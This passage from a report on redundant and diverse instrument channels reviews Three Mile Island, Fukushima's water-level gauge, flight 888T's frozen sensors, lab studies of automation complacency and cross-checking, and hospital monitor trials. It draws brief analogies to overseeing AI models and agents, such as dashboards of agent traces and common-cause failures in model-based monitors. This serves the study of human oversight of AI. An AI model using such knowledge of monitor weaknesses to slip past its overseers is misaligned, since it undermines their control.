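The staff had reasonable grounds to doubt the readings, because a thermocouple next to one that reads 1,400°C should not be at room temperature, and they had no training or procedures for these sensors. In *TMI Accident*, a memorandum written six months later, Snyder (1979), an official of the regulator, examined a report that some readings had been as high as 4,000°F (about 2,200°C). The technicians had measured about 75 millivolts, but the standard tables for this type of thermocouple stop at about 55 millivolts, or 1,370°C, so someone had extended the curve. The thermocouple's metals melt near 1,480°C, so a true reading above that temperature is impossible. Snyder suggested how a ruined thermocouple could still produce a high voltage. Its wires might fuse at several points, with each new junction adding a voltage. Intense radiation might also create a voltage across a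 broken circuit, or heat and chemical reactions might change the alloys.

Later tests supported the suspicion of damage. Rempe and Knudson report that all 52 thermocouples had failed and that 24 of them appeared to have formed junctions in new places. The hand measurements also took so long that the core cooled while the technicians were taking them, so the readings do not represent its temperatures at a single moment.

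Even so, the reason for doubting the readings should have alarmed the staff as much as the readings themselves. Porter told Miller that the thermocouples might have melted and formed new junctions. If that was true, the top of the core had at some time been near 1,480°C, far above the temperature at which the metal tubes around the fuel react with steam and release hydrogen. Even false readings, if caused by melting, were therefore evidence that the core had overheated. Parts of the fuel had reached at least 2,800°C. People who find an instrument unreliable tend to discard its readings, but they can also ask what could have made it fail in that way.

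Neutron detectors outside the reactor vessel provided another kind of evidence. Their count rose after the shutdown, when it should have kept falling, and some operators feared that the nuclear reaction was starting again. John Flint, who worked for the reactor's manufacturer, reasoned that more neutrons were reaching the detectors because steam or empty space in the vessel blocks fewer of them than water does. Together with other instruments, this convinced him that the core had been uncovered earlier that morning. George Kunder, a senior engineer, heard the explanation by late morning or early afternoon, but the count had settled by then and he did not treat it as a priority. The neutron detectors were a diverse channel, since heat did not damage them and their errors were unrelated to those of the thermocouples. However, inferring the water level from them required a physical argument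 that the panel did not supply and most of the staff did not have in mind.

The last chance of the day came at 1:50 p.m., when hydrogen burned inside the reactor building. The recorded pressure jumped by nearly two bar, sprays inside the building started automatically, and people in the control room heard a thud. The sprays depended on six pressure switches in two independent groups, each of which needed two of its three switches to agree, so a false signal from a single switch could not have started them. Most of the staff still blamed an electrical fault or an instrument malfunction. Two electrical supplies had tripped at the same moment, which made a common cause look plausible. Miller asked about the thud and accepted the explanation that the ventilation system had changed modes. He learned on Friday, two days later, that the pressure rise had been real. Agreement among duplicate channels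 persuades only people who consider the event possible, and nobody had reason to expect a burn after ten hours, because the plant's own safety analysis had predicted that a flammable amount of hydrogen would take months to build up.

### Regulatory Guide 1.97

After the accident, the American regulator required every control room to have an indicator of the relief valve's actual position. Rempe and Knudson list the methods that plants adopted: a sensor on the valve's stem, a microphone-like device that picks up the sound of flow, or a flow meter in the discharge pipe. Each method takes its signal from the valve itself or the flow through it, rather than from the command sent to the valve.

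For the rest of the plant, the regulator rewrote Regulatory Guide 1.97, which covers the instruments operators need during and after an accident. Revision 2, issued in December 1980, listed many variables and the range each instrument should cover. Three of its ideas are relevant to choosing channels.

The first is that accident instruments should remain on scale in conditions far outside normal running. For the temperature above the core, the table specified a span up to 2,300°F (1,260°C) in new plants, whereas the computer at Three Mile Island had stopped at 371°C. Under the guide, if one instrument cannot cover the whole range precisely enough, the plant should have two or more with overlapping ranges. Where a wide span would make readings too coarse for everyday use, the plant should keep a separate instrument for normal running, as Three Mile Island already did for pressure.

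The second idea applies when two displays of the same quantity differ and operators might therefore disable a safety system or fail to start one. The guide then calls for additional information that lets them deduce the true condition of the plant. The designer may add either another independent channel of the same kind (a duplicate) or a channel for a different variable that has a known relation to the first (a diverse channel). However, a duplicate does not help against a common cause of failure.

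The third requirement is that the relation to the other variable must be known. Pressuriser level had a known relation to the amount of water in the reactor, but that relation stopped holding during the accident. A diverse channel is useful only to the extent that the relation holds in the conditions in which the operator will use it. This requirement is hard to meet for learned systems. An engineer can state how the boiling point depends on pressure, but nobody can yet state with similar confidence how a pattern of activations relates to what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

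Later revisions changed the form more than these ideas. Operating reactors may still follow Revision 3, which kept the list of variables. From Revision 4 (2006) onward, the guide replaces the list with criteria for choosing variables and relies on a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Revision 5 (2019) endorses the 2016 edition of that standard and keeps the requirements for adequate range and for extra information when channels are ambiguous. Under this revision, designers should also consider common-cause failure, and the guidance extends to instruments for accidents in which the fuel has already begun to melt. Rempe and Knudson had found no comprehensive evaluation of such instruments in the guidance in 2013, 34 years after Three Mile Island and two years after the Fukushima accident had shown the need for one.

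### The water-level gauge at Fukushima Daiichi

That second accident began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power to Unit 1, including the batteries that ran its instruments. For hours the operators had no water-level reading. They connected temporary batteries, and at 9:19 p.m. the gauge came back. It showed the water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel, and at 10 p.m. it showed 55 centimetres. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), estimated in later reconstructions that the water was already below the top of the fuel early that evening, about three hours after the earthquake.

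The gauge had no float and did not touch the water's surface. It compared the weight of two columns of water, in four steps.

1. A pipe leads from the steam space at the top of the reactor vessel to a small chamber. Steam condenses there and any surplus runs back, so a second pipe below the chamber, the reference pipe, stays full to a fixed height.
2. Another pipe connects to the vessel lower down. The pressure in this pipe depends on how high the water stands in the vessel.
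3. A sensor measures the difference between the two pressures. The steam presses equally on both columns, so its pressure cancels out, and what remains is the difference in height, at roughly 10 kilopascals per metre.
4. The electronics subtract this difference from the known height of the reference column and display the result as the water level.

If H is the height of the reference column and L the height of the water in the vessel, both measured from the same point, the sensor measures H − L. The display shows H − (H − L), which is L. The fourth step relies on H being constant.

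At Unit 1 it was not constant. The reference pipe ran through the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor vessel, which became very hot. When the pressure in the reactor also fell, the boiling point of the water in the pipe fell with it, and the water evaporated. If the column loses h metres, the sensor registers (H − h) − L, while the electronics still subtract from the old H. The display now shows

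H − (H − h − L) = L + h

Every metre of water that left the reference pipe therefore added a metre to the displayed level. If the water stands at 12 metres in the reference pipe and 9 metres in the vessel, the difference is 3 metres and the gauge shows 9. If both then lose 4 metres, the difference is still 3 metres and the gauge still shows 9. If the pipe empties faster than the vessel, the displayed level rises.

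The error could reach about 7 metres. The fuel is less than 4 metres long, so such an error is enough to make a fully uncovered core appear well under water.

Unit 1 had two of these channels, A and B. In the night after the tsunami their readings were not identical, but both showed water above the fuel when the level was probably below it. The reference pipes of both channels ran through the same hot containment, so one cause affected both. More gauges of this type in the same place would have been wrong too. The mistake was a natural one in the control room, where operators saw a gauge start working again, a second gauge roughly agree with it, and an encouraging trend.

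The false reading also fitted what many people hoped. For much of the evening, managers believed that Unit 1's isolation condenser, a passive backup cooling system, was working. A working condenser would have produced a steady or rising water level.

Other kinds of evidence pointed the opposite way. That evening, radiation in the reactor building was already so high that the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, barred people from entering. Shortly before midnight, workers used a small generator to restore the containment pressure gauge, which read about 600 kilopascals, above the structure's design maximum. Yoshida then began to suspect that the condenser had stopped. Neither reading gave the water level, and both were less precise than a figure in centimetres, but they were worth more than a third level gauge because their errors did not depend on the water in a reference pipe.

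Workers settled the matter two months later, in May 2011, when they got close enough to recalibrate one of the gauges at Unit 1 and found that the water was more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel. For weeks before that, the display had shown a nearly constant level less than 2 metres below the top of the fuel. A reading that hardly moves for weeks in a damaged reactor is suspicious. Once the water in the vessel sinks below the gauge's lower pipe, the gauge can no longer measure it and registers only whatever remains in its own piping.

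The designers had allowed for an accident by extending the gauge's range to below the fuel. The extra range did not help, because the displayed value was well within the scale. The operators therefore had no obvious reason to doubt the reading, whereas those at Three Mile Island had a reason to measure by hand because an instrument had reached the end of its scale.

### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

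At Fukushima, the operators could compare two channels and draw their own conclusions. On airliners, a computer often makes the comparison because pilots do not have time. On XL Airways Germany flight 888T, the computer's rule for comparing sensors failed because a single cause affected more than one of them.

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France. XL Airways had leased the aircraft from Air New Zealand and was about to return it, and the two companies had agreed on this flight to check its systems. All seven people on board died when the aircraft hit the Mediterranean about an hour later. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2010.

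The relevant sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the flow over the wing breaks down and the wing loses lift, which is called a stall. The A320 has three such sensors, each with a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that turns to line up with the airflow. In normal operation, the flight computers use these readings to prevent a stall by stopping the pilot from raising the nose when the angle approaches the limit.

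Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water without following the procedure, which required them to cover the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze in the cold air at cruising altitude, about 32,000 feet, so their vanes stopped moving. They stopped at almost the same angle because the aircraft was flying steadily and both had been measuring the same airflow correctly until then. Their readings stayed nearly correct for the rest of the cruise, so comparing the three sensors could not have revealed a fault while the aircraft stayed at that angle.

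Later the crew descended, and at about 3,000 feet they decided to demonstrate the stall protection. To do this, a pilot lets the aircraft slow down and keeps raising the nose until the computers intervene. As the speed fell, the angle of attack grew. Sensor 3 registered the increase, but sensors 1 and 2 stayed at their matching cruise values. The computers reject a signal that differs from the other two, so they rejected the only sensor that worked. The protection never activated because the remaining two sensors still showed a safe angle of attack.

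A two-of-three vote relies on faulty sensors disagreeing with one another, as they mostly do when they fail at random times and in random ways. Ice jammed both vanes within a short time of each other in steady flight, so their wrong values matched, which is the worst case for such a vote.

One channel, the stall warning, did sound in the cockpit. Two vanes were stuck at the cruise angle, so only the third can have set it off. The warning therefore did not need a majority and followed something more like an any-of-three rule. Each rule suits its purpose, since a false warning takes some of the crew's attention while a false intervention by the flight computers could endanger the aircraft. But the warning came when the aircraft was already on the edge of a stall, low above the sea. The horizontal tail had moved to its full nose-up position as the aircraft slowed, and when the crew applied full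 power, the nose rose steeply. They did not turn the trim wheel by hand to bring it down, and they lost control. The impact came about a minute after the warning.

The crew also had a diverse channel that the ice did not affect. The airspeed indicators worked, and the programme of checks listed the speeds at which the protection should activate. If the pilots had compared the two, they would have seen the aircraft pass the listed speed without the computers intervening, and could have stopped the check while they still had a safety margin. The BEA concluded that they did not take these speeds into account. It also found that the programme came from test pilots, and that this crew carried out checks without knowing their purpose, at a much lower height than the programme called for, while rearranging their plans in flight. To use the airspeed information, the crew needed to set a limit beforehand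 and stop when they reached it.

### What case reports can establish

Cases like these are good evidence of how instruments can mislead. A position light can show what was commanded rather than the actual position, a reference pipe can empty, and ice can make two sensors agree on a wrong reading. Engineers could confirm each mechanism from wiring diagrams, physics or recorded data, without relying on anyone's memory. One well-documented case is enough to show that such a failure can happen and to justify checking other systems for the same weakness.

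Accident reports are poor evidence of how often voting among sensors helps or harms, because investigators study the flights that crash. When one sensor freezes and the other two outvote it, the aircraft lands, a mechanic replaces the part, and no accident report is written. The reports would look the same even if voting had protected aircraft a thousand times for every time it harmed one. Flight 888T therefore does not establish that two sensors, or one, would be safer than three. Measuring how often an added channel helps would require counting the cases in which it prevented an accident and those in which it made no difference, and accident files contain neither.

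Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. A reader who knows that the valve was open sees the warm pipe, the burst disc and the rising building pressure as signs of the same fault. The operators saw them among a hundred alarms, each with its usual explanation. The current reconstruction of the Three Mile Island accident took at least a decade and drew on videos of the wrecked core, laboratory tests and computer simulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigators acknowledged the problem by marking several of their judgements with the words "in retrospect". They doubted whether people with the staff's training should have inferred the extent of the damage. Some witnesses could no longer separate what they had known on the day from what they learned afterwards, and their accounts changed between interviews.

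The same facts can therefore support different verdicts. These investigators decided that licensed operators should have recognised the pressure spike as a real rise in pressure. Malone and colleagues, who studied the first 150 minutes, concluded that the errors came from inadequate equipment design, displays, procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. They disagree partly about what it is fair to expect of a person under such conditions, and more detail about the instruments would not resolve the disagreement.

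Investigators' claims about what would have prevented an accident are less certain than their accounts of what happened. A light showing the valve's true position would very likely have shortened the leak at Three Mile Island, since operators could have stopped it with one switch. It is less clear whether a wider temperature scale would have changed much, because the staff concluded little from the high hot-leg temperatures they did believe.

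A roughly comparable event occurred in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, when the relief valve stuck open. There too the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the plant suffered no serious damage. However, the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so the crew also had much less heat to deal with. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memorandum that the same error could be very serious under other conditions, and asked for clear instructions to operators. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, no new instructions had reached the control room when the accident happened 13 months later.

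## Laboratory experiments with simulated plants and cockpits

In laboratory experiments, researchers introduce every fault themselves, so they can count the faults operators catch, which accident files leave out, as well as those they miss. Researchers can also give similar groups different instruments and compare the results. However, the operators are mostly students with little practice, and faults are far more common in the simulations than in a real plant.

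### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of the experiment.

Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a computer screen. By hand, they kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the level steady. A computer did most of the third task, which was to watch four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its scale. Usually a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the shift within four seconds. Sometimes the computer did nothing and a green OK light stayed on. The participant then had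 ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer, which was in plain view, and press a key.

For half the participants, the computer caught faults at a constant rate, either 14 of the 16 in every ten-minute block or 9 of the 16. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. Both halves therefore had an average of 4.5 faults per block to catch themselves.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, the people with the alternating computer did better in every block, and they were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed. Detection stayed low among those with the constant computer. When the computer stopped catching any faults in the last 20 minutes, the constant-computer group improved but still didn't catch up.

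It made no significant difference whether the constant computer caught 56% or 88% of faults, so the number of failures people saw does not explain the result. Parasuraman and colleagues think people form a fixed idea of a machine when they first use it, and that steady performance then reinforces the idea. The alternating reliability may also have made people suspicious. The experiment did not measure what they believed.

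Participants who missed a fault may have been dividing their attention sensibly rather than being complacent. To be sure of catching every fault, they had to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or 60 times per block, to find as few as two faults. The researchers had also told them to focus on the other two tasks. But the group with the alternating computer caught many more faults and did no worse at steering or managing fuel, so the other group could apparently have checked the gauges more often without doing worse at those tasks.

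Competing tasks seem to be necessary for the effect. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, where people only had to monitor, a fallible computer aid also did not make detection worse. Workload does not predict detection in a simple way, though. Fifteen professional pilots landing in simulators had a higher workload and took longer to detect failures in gustier wind, but detection time did not rise steadily with workload.

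In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a remedy for poor monitoring that requires no new instruments, in which the system sometimes hands the automated task back to the operator. Monitoring improved whether the handover followed a model chosen in advance or depended on the operator's performance.

### Failures that leave the display looking normal

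A failed automatic monitor can raise a false alarm or stay silent during a fault. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people watch three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Participants overlooked silent failures about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, probably because a silent failure changes nothing on the display to show them where to look. They also detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

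The reliability of a display made little difference to how well people caught its failures. This may be because participants spread their attention about equally over the three displays, as eye tracking showed, although the worst one was wrong six times as often as the best. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default trust a set of displays as a whole. If so, an operator who gets an unreliable new channel alongside a reliable old one may check both equally often, and so check the new one too little.

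Pooled results from 18 earlier experiments showed that more automation improves routine performance but makes people do worse when the automation fails. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) used an air traffic control simulation to test whether a simpler aid that could expose the failure would reduce this drop in performance. One tool highlighted aircraft on course to collide or nearly collide and left the participant to separate them. Another resolved conflicts by itself. Each of the 192 participants had one or both tools and experienced a single failure. The table shows how often people missed it, compared with those who had only the resolving tool.

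| Tools provided | What failed | Change in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver only | Resolver | Baseline |
| Highlighter and resolver | Resolver | 8 points lower |
| Highlighter and resolver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighter only | Highlighter | 42 points higher |

When the highlighter worked, people also noticed the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. When the highlighter failed too, they did worse than they would have without it. The group with only the highlighter did worst, even though they were still separating the aircraft themselves and should have been more involved in the task. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied too much on the highlighting to decide where to look, so they overlooked aircraft it did not mark.

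These figures give a rough estimate of when the extra channel is worth having. When the resolver has failed, the highlighter lowers the miss rate by 8 points if it works and raises it by 15 if it has failed too. The two effects cancel out if the highlighter fails in about 35% of the cases in which the resolver does (0.65 × 8 ≈ 0.35 × 15). Above that share, adding the highlighter makes people miss more failures. The threshold is uncertain because it rests on one experiment and a difference of only 8 points. But it means that a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in a model that produces both the decision and the highlighting, can make a second channel do more harm than good.

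### Switching to a backup instrument

A backup instrument helps only if the operator turns to it when the main one fails. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, tested this with 181 psychology students who ran a simulated juice factory. The students piped juice from two supply tanks into a mixing tank and had to make as much as possible without letting the mixing tank overheat.

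Two sets of instruments showed the temperature of every tank. One was the colour of the liquid, from deep blue to deep red, and the other was a row of gauges. Each student practised with only one set. The researchers then explained that the other set gave the same information and told the students to switch to it if they had trouble. About halfway through each of three rounds, one set began to show the supply tanks as cool whatever their real temperature. The table gives the share of students who reached the production target without overheating the tank.

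| Practised with | What failed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Colours | Nothing | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| Gauges | Nothing | 66% | 62% | 69% |

Students did about as well as usual when the unfamiliar set failed. When the familiar set failed, most of them overheated the tank, although the correct temperatures were on the same screen. They could have worked out which set was wrong, because the reading for the mixing tank was still correct and rose when they added supposedly cool juice.

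A second experiment, with 36 students, recorded how long each decision took. The students did not slow down after the instruments failed, which suggests that they never stopped to think about the contradiction. However, students who had practised with the colours and then lost them added about a gallon less juice per decision in each new round. This delayed the overheating but did not prevent it.

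Perhaps they had not noticed that the instruments disagreed. To test this, Youmans and Ohlsson (2006), in *Fast and Frugal Operators Sub-Optimally Adapt To Machine Failure*, added a warning that paused the simulation, drew arrows between the two sets and announced a potential mismatch. All 102 students in this experiment had practised with the colours. Without a malfunction, between 88% and 100% succeeded in each round. With a malfunction, the warning didn't help, even though it made the problem hard to overlook. In the three rounds, 38%, 29% and 53% succeeded without the warning, compared with 32%, 38% and 32% with it.

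One reason may be that the warning did not tell students which set of instruments to trust. Youmans and Ohlsson also summarise unpublished experiments that tested training. In one, students got extra instruction and filled in a worksheet on how the supply tanks affect the mixing tank. In another, they practised finding out which of the two sets was faulty. Both kinds of training made students somewhat better at running the factory in all conditions, but few switched instruments when they needed to.

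These results call for some caution. The success rate without a warning in the first round was 6% in 2005 and 38% in 2006, after the same kind of practice, so the exact figures are not very stable. The students were also beginners, and Youmans and Ohlsson describe no training in which students ran the factory on the backup instruments alone, which seems the obvious thing to try. At Three Mile Island, experienced staff did fetch other measuring equipment, but there a gauge had visibly reached the end of its scale, whereas the juice factory's faulty instruments kept showing ordinary temperatures.

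### Combining many readings at a glance

Sometimes the operator has to combine readings from all the channels. Mabry (1988), in *A Detection Theory Analysis of Visual Display Performance*, measured how close people come to the ideal √N gain in sensitivity from N independent readings. Sorkin supervised the study, which extended an unpublished experiment by Sorkin and Weldon.

On each trial, up to 16 readings flashed on a screen. The readings had a mean of 1.6 in normal cases and 2.4 in the cases participants had to detect, with a standard deviation of 0.89 in both. An ideal observer would therefore have a d′ of about 0.9 with a single reading and about 3.6 with all 16. The readings appeared as two-digit numbers or as gauges with a bright bar, arranged in a row or a square. Eight people each did thousands of trials, four with each of two ways of spacing the readings.

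When the display lasted half a second, participants came close to the ideal with a few readings and fell further behind as the number grew. At 233 milliseconds, the arrangement mattered a great deal:

- With numbers, performance stopped improving at about two readings, so the other 14 were useless.
- With a square of gauges, it stopped improving at about nine.
- With a row of gauges, it was still improving at 16.

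The row of gauges kept this advantage even at 117 milliseconds, when the square levelled off at about four and people did no better than chance with numbers. Mabry also estimated how much each reading influenced the answers. Only a few numbers near the centre had much influence, whereas participants used more of the gauges. This is probably because people can see the average height of a row of bars without reading each one.

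Mabry fitted a model in which the observer adds random errors to those of the instruments:

d′ = D / √((V + P)/N + C)

D is the difference between the two averages, and V is the variance of the readings (the square of their standard deviation). The person adds variance P in reading each one and variance C in combining them or deciding. More readings reduce the effect of V and P but not of C, so sensitivity can never exceed D/√C. Suppose that P is zero and C is 0.1. With Mabry's readings, 16 gauges would then give a d′ of 2.1 instead of 3.6, and no number of gauges could raise it above 2.5. The operator's error in combining readings or deciding acts like an error that all the channels share, even if the instruments are independent.

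A computer could calculate the average without adding this error, and operators often have more than half a second. In Sorkin and Weldon's experiment, people who saw the display for about a second came close to the ideal with every format, though less so with 9 or 16 readings.

Numbers sometimes work better than gauges. Mabry cites an experiment by Lincoln and Cahill (1965) in which people detected out-of-tolerance values faster with numbers than with meters. The results probably conflict because the tasks differed. Mabry's participants had to judge whether all the readings were slightly high, while Lincoln and Cahill's had to find a value outside its limits. To choose a display, a designer therefore needs to know whether a fault will shift many channels slightly or cause a large change in one.

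### Displays that depend on more sensors

Ecological interface design displays the relations between readings, such as the link between pressure and temperature that operators at Three Mile Island had to work out for themselves. It might also draw the heat entering a vessel next to the heat leaving it, so that an imbalance is visible as a shape. The conventional alternative, a mimic diagram, shows the pipes and tanks with each measurement beside them.

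The ecological display needs more data, because a computer can draw a heat balance only if it knows every flow and temperature involved. *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) examined how sensor placement affected operators running a simulated pasteurisation plant. The ecological display appeared to help them diagnose faults when dedicated sensors supplied its data. When the computer had to derive the same quantities from sensors further away, the display still helped operators detect faults and reason about them, but their diagnoses became less accurate. On average, neither interface was better than the other.

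A later experiment tested each type of interface with two levels of instrumentation, one fully adequate and the other only minimally so. Operators diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and full instrumentation. When sensors were sparse, performance fell with both interfaces, but it fell much more with the ecological one. Performance was then slightly worse with the ecological display than with the mimic diagram, though this difference was not statistically significant.

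How much the new display helps therefore depends on whether the plant also has the extra sensors, and vice versa. A plant that installed only the display might gain nothing, and one that installed only the sensors would gain less than if it had installed both.

Errors in derived values are a plausible reason for the steeper fall. Suppose the computer estimates the flow into a heater from a meter 50 metres upstream, and the pipe leaks in between. The heat balance then looks wrong at the heater, and the operator blames the heater. A mimic diagram would show the meter in its true position and a blank at the heater, so the operator could see that the flow there had not been measured. A dashboard that condenses the traces of many AI agents into one score could mislead operators in the same way if the traces omit some of the agents' steps.

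### Checking alarms against raw data

People may start to ignore alarms if most are false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Four laboratory experiments tested whether letting operators look at the data behind an alarm helps.

In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was valid. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most people adopted one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered. In the second, participants could check, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This was still true in the third, which varied how much effort a check took. In the fourth, participants also had other tasks to do, and the workload did affect the result.

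Access to raw data seems to work well for people who have time to use it. Checking takes time, however, so operators may neglect their other work. People also check selectively. In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, Günzler and Manzey discuss evidence that people accept a little uncertainty when they act on an alarm, but not when they overrule one. This guards against missed faults but can lead to unnecessary interventions.

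People made good use of raw data in these experiments, but the students running the juice factory ignored a backup that was just as easy to see. The difference is more likely to come from what the second channel showed than from workload, since running the factory was the students' only task. The check showed participants whether the alarm was valid, after which they knew what to do. The mismatch warning showed students only that one of two instruments was wrong, and they had to work out which.

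### A second observer

Organisations also assign a second operator to the same task, which helps most if the two people miss faults independently. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested whether people work that independently when they know about each other.

The 36 participants operated a simulated chemical plant and had three tasks, two of them manual. In the third, an automatic system announced a diagnosis, such as a high temperature, which participants could verify by opening two raw readings. Half of the participants worked alone. The other half believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. Partners could not see each other's screens or talk.

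People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing. The gap widened over the 48 minutes because people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with partners slightly less. Together, the two partners covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone.

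If two people worked independently and each checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, together they would cover about 137. If each checked 85, they would cover about 119. The real pairs covered slightly more than 119, so they lost coverage because each partner checked less, not because both checked the same diagnoses.

This experiment measured how people checked the automatic system but not how well they detected failures, because the system never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments that included failures. People who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, the two partners did no better than one person. Pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment checked about as carefully as people working alone, and as a team they found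 more failures.

Promising people individual feedback takes little effort, and without it a second observer may add little. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three would then still be more reliable than one person, but larger crews would be less reliable. All the partners in these experiments were human, so the results leave open whether people also check less when they know that an AI model is checking the same work.

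### The rarity of real faults

The most serious objection to these experiments is that the simulated faults are far too frequent. In the complacency experiment, people had to catch between 12 and 42 faults an hour while the computer was working. Even the best of Foroughi and colleagues' displays was wrong 5% of the time. A control-room operator who waits months for a serious fault may check the instruments less often and need more evidence to conclude that something is wrong, so detection rates are probably higher in the laboratory than in real control rooms.

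The direct evidence on failure frequency is mixed. Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, had ten pilots fly simulated Moon landings. Pilots who experienced failures in 75% of their landings diagnosed them better than pilots who experienced failures in 25%. In the complacency experiment, people who had seven faults to catch per block did not detect a larger share than people who had two. The results may differ because diagnosis improves with practice, whereas recognising a visible pointer takes little skill once someone looks at it. With only ten pilots, the difference between the pilot groups could also be partly due to chance.

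Experiments with a single failure answer part of the objection. Bowden and colleagues' participants had no earlier failures to keep them alert, yet they still benefited from a second tool when it worked and performed worse when it failed. The effects of adding a channel therefore do not depend on frequent faults. These experiments need many participants, because each provides only one observation. They also can't reproduce years of uneventful work, and participants may suspect that something will go wrong.

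For these reasons, comparisons between instruments are more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the detection rates are. The objection is weaker for some learned systems than for reactors. A model that gets one answer in 20 wrong is about as reliable as Foroughi and colleagues' best display, so people who check its answers will meet errors about as often as the participants did. The objection applies fully when the operator is watching for something the model has never done before.

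## Alarm records and hospital trials of added monitors

Hospitals have experienced staff and real emergencies, which laboratory experiments lack, and researchers have tested added monitors there on thousands of cases. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the extra monitor, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Researchers can then count both the problems that staff noticed and the patients who came to harm.

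Evidence from hospitals applies to learned systems mostly where it concerns the operators. Nurses and anaesthetists divide their attention among several displays, wait for rare events and hear many false alarms. Patients are less comparable to AI models. Human bodies resemble one another, so doctors know what a healthy oxygen level is, and they have a treatment for many abnormal readings. Nobody has comparable norms for a new AI model.

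### Oximeters during surgery

A pulse oximeter passes light through the skin, usually at a fingertip, to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Without one, an anaesthetist must rely on the patient's appearance and on blood samples. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviews five randomised trials of these devices. By far the largest trial (Moller and colleagues, 1993) followed 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark, in operating theatres with and without oximeters.

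Staff diagnosed low oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without. If low oxygen was equally common in both groups, staff without an oximeter missed about 19 of every 20 cases. Staff also acted on the readings, ordering extra oxygen for 13.3% of monitored patients leaving the recovery room, compared with 3.5% of the others. They also gave monitored patients naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioid painkillers on breathing, more often.

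Despite this, the monitored patients did not do better overall. Of these patients, 10% had complications and 1.1% died in hospital, compared with 9.4% and 1.0% of the others. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%. One result favoured the oximeter. During operations, staff found signs of a poor blood supply to the heart muscle in 12 monitored patients and 26 others. This was one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

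The 0.4% figure includes only the low oxygen that staff noticed. In a smaller trial, the same Danish group measured how often oxygen actually ran low by attaching oximeters to every patient and hiding the readings of half the patients from staff. In the recovery room, low oxygen was 1.5 to 3 times as common among patients whose readings were hidden. Seeing the readings therefore helped staff prevent or correct low oxygen, as well as notice it. A company could test a new monitor for software agents in the same way, by running it on every agent and showing its warnings to only some of the people overseeing them.

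The anaesthetists in the large trial thought the oximeter was more useful than the trial's results suggest. Eighteen per cent recalled a case in which an oximeter had helped to avoid a serious event, and 80% felt more secure with one. They may have been right about individual cases, but an anaesthetist who responds to an alarm and sees the patient recover can't know what would have happened without the alarm. Reviews of accidents have a similar weakness. Pedersen and colleagues cite an analysis of malpractice claims in which reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the harmful respiratory events, but the reviewers had no comparison group and knew how each case had ended.

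### A second signal during labour

Oximeters added a measurement that staff otherwise had only now and then. In fetal monitoring, a diverse channel can be tested alongside one that already runs continuously. Staff commonly follow the baby's heart rate during labour, but some patterns are hard to interpret. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, might settle the doubtful cases, because one part of the trace, the ST segment, can change when the heart muscle is short of oxygen.

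Belfort and colleagues tested whether adding ST analysis to fetal heart-rate monitoring helped in a trial of 11,108 women, *A randomized trial of intrapartum fetal ECG ST-segment analysis* (2015). All the women had the same equipment, but for half of them it displayed only the fetal heart rate. For the others, staff could also consult the ST analysis when the heart-rate pattern was uncertain.

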